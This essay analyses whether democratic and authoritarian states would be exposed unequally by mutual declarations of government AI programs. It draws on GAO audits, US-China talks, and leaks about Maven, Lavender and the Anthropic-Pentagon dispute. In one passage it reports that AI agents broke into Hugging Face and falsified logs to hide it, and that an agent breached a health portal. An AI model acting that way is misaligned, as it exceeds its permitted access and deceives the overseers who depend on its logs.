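# Unequal transparency of democratic and authoritarian government AI programs under mutual declarations

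## What a declaration of government AI would contain

Governments run AI systems that the public never sees. Armed forces use them to sort surveillance images and suggest targets, intelligence services use them to search intercepted messages, and cyber units use them to look for flaws in software. If states agree to limit what these organizations may do with AI, each state will want to know what systems the others have, and the simplest way to find out is to require every state to disclose its own. In a mutual declaration, each party to an agreement gives the others an agreed set of information about its own programs.

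An objection dating from Cold War debates over arms inspection is that such an exchange would be lopsided. An auditor, legislator, judge or newspaper might contradict a democratic government's false declaration, but this is much less likely where the government controls the press and the courts. The same form could therefore place a heavier burden on the democratic government.

The declarations concern government-internal AI, meaning models and systems that a state's military, intelligence or security bodies build, adapt or run for their own use and do not offer to the public. These are harder for outsiders to examine than almost any product a technology company sells.

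### Public models and government models

Anyone with an account can test a commercial chatbot. A university group can send it thousands of questions about nerve agents and publish how often it refuses. Another group can then repeat the test and dispute the result. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers set during training), outsiders can run the model on their own computers, remove its refusals and test what information it can provide.

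Outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network. They have no account there, often don't know the model's name, and cannot tell which version is running. Testing the commercial version is a poor substitute, because a military customer may have trained its copy further on secret data, removed its refusals, or connected it to tools that the public one lacks.

Sometimes the part of an AI system that matters is its data, not its model. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes how a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. A Military Times investigation cited in the essay traced the likely cause to outdated data in the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform that Palantir makes and the Pentagon uses. The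 data still classed the school as a military compound. If that account is right, no amount of questioning a public model would have revealed the fault.

Accidents involving military AI may also be less likely to become public than those involving commercial AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both intrusions had a victim outside the company who could complain in public, but an agent that went wrong inside a sealed military network might have no outside victim.

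### An example agreement

Suppose that a group of states agree not to use AI to help build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or to mount destructive cyberattacks, and that each must declare its government-internal AI to the others once a year. No such treaty exists. The five items below are illustrative, and negotiators might well choose others.

1. Programs and responsible bodies. The state names every program that builds or runs AI for its military, intelligence and security bodies, and the office that answers for it. The obvious way to cheat is to leave a program out. A rival that has never heard of the program will not notice the gap.

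2. Computing sites. The state gives the location and rough capacity of the data centres where these programs train and run their models. Large sites need buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, so a rival with satellites can check part of this entry from above. A modest model on a few rented servers leaves hardly any such trace.

3. Models and their suppliers. For each model the state gives a name, a version and an origin: built in-house, bought, or adapted from a commercial or freely downloadable model. Under the example ban it would also have to say whether it had removed the safeguards that make the commercial version refuse questions about weapons. A supplier's name is useful to a rival because it leads to a company with staff, accounts and other customers.

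4. Permitted uses. The state sets out what operators may do with each model and what they may not. This entry bears most directly on the ban, and it is very hard to check, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair will find the same flaws for attackers. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about targeting, for which an army can re-task a model built for logistics or surveillance.

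5. Safety tests passed. The state lists the tests, who ran them and the results. One test might measure how much useful help the model gives a trained biologist who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous; another might check whether it carries out an order to disable a power grid. A full answer has a cost, because a rival could read the failed tests as a list of weak points. This is the transparency-security trade-off: access sufficient to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

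The example ban covers use but not possession. A laboratory working on defences against disease has good reason to keep a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens, and a state that declares such a model has not violated the ban by having it. A complete and truthful list would therefore not prove that nobody had misused the models on it. The declaration gives other parties statements to test, but testing them requires separate measures.

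### How other states would check it

Verification means judging, from all available evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. People often use the word for inspection alone, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival will use any evidence it has.

A state collects some of the information it needs to check another state's compliance through national technical means, which are its own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited long-range nuclear weapons and gave neither side a right to send inspectors. These means would work unevenly for government AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre under construction, and an intercepted call might reveal an undeclared program, but neither is likely to show what a particular model did on a given day.

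An agreement may also allow inspections. States usually accept these only with managed access, which lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the agreement. At a declared data centre, an inspector might read the log of which models ran and when, while the host covers the screens that show targets.

Outside evidence is everything others know about a state's program apart from its declaration and inspections under the agreement. Some of it comes from national technical means. The rest comes from audit reports, budget hearings, court filings, job advertisements, leaks and newspaper stories, which is where democratic and authoritarian states differ most.

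Many arms agreements have made do with very little checking. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 of them, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight:

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states say |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism |
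| None | No oversight at all |

Nearly 40% of the agreements were at the bottom level, more than at any other. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

These counts are rough. They came from a two-day research sprint and give a minor pact the same weight as a superpower treaty. The essay also lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors. The counts still help place the example agreement. With declarations alone, it would be at the second level, and it would reach the top level only if the parties let an independent body inspect.

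### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, though their talks fall some way short of such a declaration. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and will set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council published almost the same text but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

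The announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not settle which incidents would count or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who spoke to VOA, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, so the scheme he described covers company models. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, also included deliberate attacks that use AI.

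Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, described the plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's released text, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from it. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", to share ways of keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Nobody releases government-internal AI, so an exchange about testing models before release would not cover it.

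Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain always under human control and does not mention weapons. Bessent went further on CNBC the next day. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later in the interview he limited the promise to a "major military operation", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. These are very different commitments, and no document settles which one the presidents made. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump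 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Shenzhen understanding does at least concern what armed forces do with AI. The natural next step would be to propose declaring the models themselves, but neither side appears to have done so. Neither the September texts on the dialogue nor the reports of Bessent's speech and interview mention such a proposal, though someone may have raised it in a closed meeting. The nearest topic on the public agenda is the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which Bessent floated in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The example agreement deals with the same capabilities, but in the hands of the negotiating governments.

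The September arrangement counts as consultation on the scale that Wan and colleagues use. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still saw some use in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information meant to reduce suspicion, usually without inspection or penalty.

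Trump has sent conflicting signals. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. It is unclear whether their officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

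### Open states, closed states and the claim in three steps

Here, an open state is one where people can examine officials and contradict them in public, and a closed state is one where they cannot. These are the two ends of a range, and real countries lie between them. An elected government may have severe secrecy laws and a timid press. An authoritarian government may publish tenders for military software because it needs companies to bid. Openness also varies within a country. A legislative committee may discuss an army's purchase of a logistics system in open session, while an intelligence service's model stays secret for decades.

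Americans learned from a television interview what their president had promised about military AI in the Shenzhen understanding, and they still have no text of it. But in that interview a journalist could ask Bessent whether the cabinet was divided over China, a week after he had pointed to another department's failure to put a company on a trade blacklist, as Mint reports.

The claim that open states would lose from equal declarations, and so would reject them, has three steps. Any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

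1. Outsiders learn more about the government AI of open states than about that of closed states. This is a question of fact, and the answer may differ by program. An open state's most secret work could be as well hidden as anyone's.

2. Identical declarations are therefore unequal. This does not follow automatically, because exposure cuts both ways. It can cost an open state secrets and embarrass it over small errors, but it also gives other parties a reason to believe what that state declares. Anyone who calls the exchange unequal has to say whether the inequality lies in what a state gives up or in what it learns about its rival.

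3. Open societies will therefore refuse such declarations. This is a prediction about politics. Governments do sign lopsided agreements when the alternative looks worse, and the alternative here may be to know even less about a rival's military AI than a doubtful declaration would reveal.

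## What auditors, inspectors general and legislatures expose

The claim that outsiders learn more about government AI in open states rests partly on the work of official overseers. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal departments on behalf of Congress. Inspectors general audit their own departments with some independence from the leadership, and congressional committees hold hearings, demand reports and control funding. All of them have examined military AI, publishing a good deal about how the Pentagon manages its programs but rather little about what its models can do.

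### How an audit reaches the public

Congress starts most of these audits. One of the most recent, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. It began with a provision in a Senate committee report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill. A House provision also led to GAO's 2022 review of military AI strategy. Senators can also request audits, as Gary Peters and Thom Tillis did for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), on how agencies buy AI. Committee reports are public, so a foreign intelligence officer may know two years ahead what American auditors will examine.

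Federal law gives the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, a right to Pentagon records. If the Pentagon does not provide them within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the head of the department, who has 20 days to respond. A designated Pentagon official handles day-to-day requests, checking that each one falls within the scope of the audit and that GAO's auditors hold the right security clearances before they see anything classified. To see war plans, auditors also need approval from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy.

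Congress also ordered a check on how well this works, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025). GAO worked on 741 audits of the Pentagon between October 2021 and August 2024. It named five in which it had trouble getting documents, and the inspector general examined three of them. The department's own rule allows 21 days to decide on access, but GAO waited 10 months for operation plans in a review of new Army and Marine Corps units, 12 months for documents in a review of law-of-war policy, and 23 months in all for papers on nuclear weapons. In the Army and Marine Corps case, the Pentagon official assigned to help told the inspector general that the policy office had turned down the first request without any formal process, and that he or she did not know how to start one. GAO did not use the 20-day letter in any of the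 three cases.

These were GAO's hard cases, and its officials were satisfied with the service they received on ordinary requests. But five out of 741 is a poor guide to what would happen if an auditor asked for the test results of a classified cyber model. Nobody has published how many of the other audits sought material that sensitive.

GAO sends its draft reports to the Pentagon before publication. Officials there comment on the findings and review the text for restricted but unclassified material (a sensitivity review) and for classified material (a security review). The deadline is 30 days. The DoD Inspector General cites GAO figures showing that, over six months of 2023, 26 sensitivity reviews took 40 days on average and two security reviews took 77. The audited department thus has a large say in which facts are published, although the conclusions remain GAO's.

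Readers of the public version of an audit report often cannot tell how much was removed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the public version of a restricted report issued a month earlier, and it notes in a single sentence that it omits information the Pentagon deemed sensitive. Two of the three reports in the inspector general's sample have numbers ending in C, GAO's mark for a classified report, so the public has little more than their titles. For the acquisitions review, GAO staff picked civilian projects largely from public AI inventories, which omit defense and intelligence systems. For the Pentagon, they read a classified list of more than 200 AI activities and examined four in depth, while the rest of the list stayed secret.

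Audits are also slow. GAO worked on its Responsible AI review from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned but detailed blog post. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the review's main survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The answers were therefore at least fourteen months old when published, though GAO updated its project descriptions to March 2026. An office could have replaced the AI model it was asked about in that time.

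### The review of October 2026

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that troops will adopt them faster. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the effort.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Five were the armed services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. The others were Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, but that the true number was probably higher. Ten projects are less than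 3% of that total, and GAO cautioned that the results cannot be generalized to the rest.

The department had finished 35 of the 64 lines of work by April 2026, Military Times reports. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The council where different parts of the department were supposed to share information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four of the ten components said they had problems during that period that meetings might have eased.

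Officials from six of the ten projects said they had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. These figures come from EconoTimes and a National Public Radio (NPR) story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. An office that has identified risks may well be more careful than one that has found none. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memorandum, which lacks the force of a department instruction. None of the ten projects therefore broke a binding rule by ignoring the tenets.

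Bot Mutiny reports two written answers that matter more for a declaration. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work that worries other states would take place. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the Air Force cannot inspect the models it buys, it would struggle to describe them accurately to China.

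GAO also described the ten projects in an appendix, and the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* relayed the descriptions to its readers. The Army wants AI sensors on its planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle to detect and track enemy drones, and the Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed sea craft. Special Operations Command is developing a system called CHAOS, meant to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building AI agents that combine data from several sources in one interface based on a large language model. The Marines are testing agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters, and the Space Force wants AI to distinguish disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit.

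A rival can easily learn a fair amount from this: the bodies in charge, some program names, one outside partner and the stated purpose of each project. The Pentagon checks drafts for secrets, so it was presumably willing to let Moscow read this information.

### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general has audited AI governance (2020), the supervision of contracts for Project Maven (2022) and the Advana data platform (2026). Maven, begun in 2017, uses AI to find objects in imagery and video. The contracts evaluation covered how officials oversaw the suppliers, not how often the software misidentified objects. The public first learned that Google was working on the project from leaks, not from auditors.

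The 2020 audit came closer to revealing something a rival could use. The auditors found that the military organizations and contractors they examined did not consistently protect their AI data. Some systems did not enforce strong passwords, and some operators did not review their networks for unusual activity. These findings would have interested a foreign hacking unit, even if it did not know exactly which networks were weak. Publishing them also put pressure on the Pentagon to fix the faults. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore arises well before any treaty inspection, and the United States has accepted some of the security risk for domestic reasons.

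Inspectors general also record how departments respond to questions. In the audit of GAO's access, the DoD Inspector General asked the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy to spell out the steps for releasing highly sensitive documents. The under secretary's office did not reply, which the Inspector General noted in the published report. One of GAO's five main contacts in the three cases had received none of the department's written guidance. The delays look at least partly like disorganization, so a foreign analyst should be slow to assume that the United States is hiding something whenever a document is missing.

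By law, the Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's audit that touches operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if he judges that national security requires it. He must then give Congress his reasons, so some legislators learn of the blocked audit, though the public may never hear of it.

### What legislators learn and what they can repeat

Congress adds reporting requirements in the defense authorization act it passes each year. The number of reports the Pentagon must send Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Some of the requirements directly concern AI. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report periodically, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. This reporting resembles the permitted-uses entry in the example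 declaration, except that it goes to a congressional committee.

A duty to report does not guarantee a careful report. Fortune quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, telling an audience that he loads the relevant papers into an AI system and has it draft an annual report in five hours, a task that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The old reports may have been no better, but a legislator who relies on an AI-drafted one depends on which papers the department chose to load.

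Open hearings mostly produce statements of policy and complaints about management. At one in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said the Pentagon had plenty of people in charge but too little clarity about who was responsible for what, according to Military Times. In closed hearings, members can ask about particular systems. Funding amounts for secret programs appear in classified annexes, which members read in secure rooms and may not quote.

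Legislators can therefore know that an official statement is false and be unable to correct it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at an open hearing whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but he could not lawfully say so. The public learned the truth in June, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Similarly, if the United States made a false declaration about a secret AI model, members of both parties in Congress might know it was false while the other signatories did not.

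Still, legislators who cannot reveal a program can complain in general terms. On 21 September 2026 Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees for the armed services, intelligence and defence spending, wrote that "recent events" had deepened their concern that agencies were putting speed ahead of governance. The extract in Military Times does not identify the events, so a rival reading it would learn only that something had alarmed three well-informed senators.

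Congress can also order an agency to follow an auditor's advice, which GAO cannot do. According to a GAO letter cited by Legis1, a site that follows Congress, the Pentagon had 1,567 open recommendations, 53 of them high priority. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two earlier recommendations on AI. The first, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, concerns who is responsible for which parts of the department's AI work. The second is to name an official and set a timeline for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed to the first in 2022 and now expects to finish in April 2027.

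### Set against the example declaration

The audits and hearings described so far cover the five items of the example declaration very unevenly.

| Item | What American oversight has made public | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and responsible bodies | A total of at least 378 uses, ten projects described, the offices in charge | The classified list of activities |
| Computing sites | News that the Pentagon dropped one shared platform for developing AI | Locations and capacity |
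| Models and suppliers | A few partners, such as Johns Hopkins; the Air Force's complaint about opaque models | Versions, and safeguards removed |
| Permitted uses | The general purpose of each of the ten projects | The rules for operators of a particular model |
| Safety tests passed | Whether an office had identified risks or expected to monitor its system | The tests and their results |

Because GAO staff were still following up on a 2022 recommendation about the shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, they learned of its end from a September 2025 memo. Such follow-up gives outsiders a dated record of what became of a program, sometimes years after officials stopped talking about it.

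Most of what the auditors found concerns management, such as seven vacant posts and a council without a charter. These findings don't show whether a Pentagon model could help design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, because how well an office is run doesn't indicate how dangerous its models are.

One GAO finding bears more directly on the ban. GAO reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 "clarified that Responsible AI is to utilize models free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses. Usage policies are the terms on which a company lets customers use its model. They are distinct from a model's trained tendency to refuse, and removing one does not necessarily remove the other. Still, this public American document would give a foreign government good reason to ask which safeguards the Pentagon's copies still have.

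The audits also show how hard it would be for the United States to fill in the first item accurately. The Pentagon could sign a false declaration without knowing it, because its headquarters lacked a reliable count of the department's AI projects. In 2020 the inspector general advised the Pentagon to develop a way to count them accurately. In 2022 GAO found that the department's inventory left out classified activities. Four years later officials were still seeking information and believed that their figure of 378 was too low.

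Civilian agencies did badly at a similar task, although secrecy was much less of an obstacle. An order from Trump's first term requires them to list their AI uses every year. When GAO checked the lists of 20 agencies in 2023, only five gave comprehensive information for each use, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. Some agencies listed the same system twice, two included technology that was not AI, and nine included research projects that the rules excluded. GAO counted 375 public uses at NASA, but the government's consolidated list included only 33. The agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions.

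A treaty partner comparing two such lists might well mistake an error for concealment. An auditor's explanation of the error would be more believable than a diplomat's. A state whose auditors report only to its leadership may make just as many errors, but it has no independent auditor to explain them.

### Britain and Canada

Other democracies expose their military AI through different offices, and some expose less. In 2025 the British Ministry of Defence published a report on responsible AI. A November 2024 directive requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for the subject. The ministry is reporting on itself, so the report is closer to a declaration than an audit. It can describe procedures and admit gaps, but outsiders have to take the ministry's word for both.

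Parliament provides some of the missing challenge to the government's own account. A House of Lords committee took evidence from ministers, officers, companies and academics for *Proceed with Caution* (2023), its report on AI in weapon systems. Among other things, it urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, Britain could not reliably declare which of its systems were autonomous weapons under a treaty. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 on whether British defence had the skills and industry to use AI. Neither inquiry gave Parliament a way to inspect classified models.

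The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses and can see classified material, oversees secret work. The prime minister can require it to omit from a published report anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks these omissions with asterisks, so readers know where something is missing. GAO's 2022 public version does not show where material was left out.

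Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has stronger rights on paper than GAO has over American intelligence agencies. Parliament created it in 2019 to review national security work in any federal department, including the military and the agency that intercepts foreign communications. It is entitled to any information a department holds except cabinet confidences. It can therefore follow one system across several organizations, for example if a military unit runs a model that an intelligence agency trained. Its public reports are also redacted, so a foreign government mainly learns that independent reviewers could have examined a program.

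### The intelligence agencies

American auditors have the least power where the example ban would matter most. GAO can sue for many kinds of records, but not for those on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has resisted GAO audits for decades. It has its own inspector general, but the CIA director can halt the inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds if he explains why to the congressional intelligence committees.

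The October 2026 survey covered two Pentagon intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The NSA, which intercepts communications and would be a likely place for AI that finds flaws in foreign software, was not among the ten organizations covered. Cyber Command was included, but its only project in the survey was the data interface it is building with Johns Hopkins. The survey did not show whether the United States had an AI system for attacking power grids.

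Open and closed states differ much less on secret programs than the volume of American paperwork suggests. Closed states also audit their armed forces, though their rivals seldom see the results. The remaining difference is that officials outside the agencies, including some from the opposition, may know about a secret American program.

### Oversight since 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials. Their successors now know that a president can dismiss them without notice, and that a court may not reinstate them even if it finds the dismissal unlawful.

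Their offices have kept working. The audit critical of the Pentagon's policy office came out in August 2025, seven months after Storch's dismissal. But published reports are a biased measure of independence, because there is no document to show when an inspector general decides not to open an awkward inquiry into an AI program.

Two other changes are relevant to the safety-tests item. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. The office independently checks how weapons perform in realistic trials and reports to Congress every year. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty Responsible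 AI posts while the restructuring continued.

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In an email, the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations. Eight days after publication it had carried out neither, though that is too soon to mean much. It did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

GAO is harder for a president to control because it belongs to the legislature and only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General. But the President nominates the Comptroller General, from candidates a congressional commission may recommend, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term ended in December 2025, which opened the post during Trump's second term.

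If the people inside the Pentagon who might contradict a false entry in an American declaration are fewer and easier to dismiss, their silence gives a rival weaker evidence that the entry is true. Published audits still reveal much the same details about programs and partners, so the United States could keep most of the exposure while gaining less credibility from it.

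## What leaks, reporters, suppliers and courts expose

An auditor needs clearance to see a secret program, and the department under audit helps decide what the public may read. Leaks and lawsuits bypass at least one of these controls. They have revealed more than audits have about which companies supply military AI and what armies do with it, but they come irregularly and sometimes very late.

Most leaks start with an insider who has a motive, such as a moral objection or a grudge. The insider needs someone who can publish, usually a reporter whom the government cannot easily silence. Private suppliers make such leaks more likely, because many of their engineers joined to build consumer products and the company has its own reputation and contract terms to protect. Judges and freedom of information laws can also force a government to release documents, even when no insider wants to talk.

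### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage and described it in a news release that July, according to Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter*. The Pentagon had not told the public that Google was helping.

Many of Google's staff did not know either. In late February 2018 information about the work appeared on an internal mailing list, and some employees were furious. Conger and Cameron made the work public on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo, relying on people who had no permission to speak publicly. *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported that a Google spokesperson confirmed the partnership the same day. Outsiders could not check Google's statement that its software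 flagged images for human review and had no offensive use.

About 4,000 employees then signed a petition asking Google to promise never to build warfare technology, and a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. CNN reported these details, according to Best Practice AI, a site that catalogues business uses of AI.

Because of the leak, the Pentagon lost a supplier, but Maven continued with others, including Palantir. A rival reading the news in 2018, about eleven months after the project began, would have learned the name of a company to watch or hack, but very little about how well the software worked. The inspector general's review of Maven's contracts four years later did not supply that information.

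### Lavender

Leaks about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, revealed much more about how an army used its AI. Abraham (2024) published *‘Lavender’* on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972, which produced it with its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. UPI (2024) reports that the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, put the number at 37,000. According to The Conversation, a second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family.

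The officers also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and that the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten. In the example declaration, these details would fall under permitted uses and safety tests, the two entries that American audits cover least.

Months earlier, Israel's military had said openly that an AI system named the Gospel helped it select targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The new information was that another system listed individual people and that officers relied on it heavily.

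The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it had no AI for identifying terrorists or predicting who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts. Both describe a military tool for assembling information about suspected fighters, but they differ on whether it predicts who is a fighter and how carefully officers check the result. Later that month, the Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In it, a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning in 2021 to find members of Hamas.

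Six sources are a respectable number for a press investigation, but all were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) cautioned that nobody had verified their accounts. Readers cannot tell whether all six worked in the same place or how typical their experience was. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Lavender and three other Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them, which it has not done.

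The disagreement would matter for a declaration even if both sides were sincere. Israel could leave Lavender off a list of AI programs without breaking the agreement if it is just a database, but not if it scores people by their resemblance to known fighters, as the officers described. The leak would give other parties a reason to ask, but only access to the software or an unusually candid answer would show which description is right.

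A later case in Israel shows that a supplier may also rely on reporters. The Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli military unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review only after the story appeared, found evidence supporting parts of it, and cut off some services to the unit in September 2025.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Reporters covered the dispute in January and February, citing unnamed sources. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order presents most of the following facts as undisputed.

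American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The public knew about the agreement but not which safeguards the military's version still had.

The commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and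 mass surveillance of Americans.

In the case of the example ban, a foreign government worried about destructive cyberattacks can read in an American court document that a supplier's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. But the government still does not know whether anyone used Claude for such an operation, or whether Claude's training would have made it refuse.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that the military, not a company, decides how to use its tools within the law. On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth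 gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke a law compelling it to provide its services.

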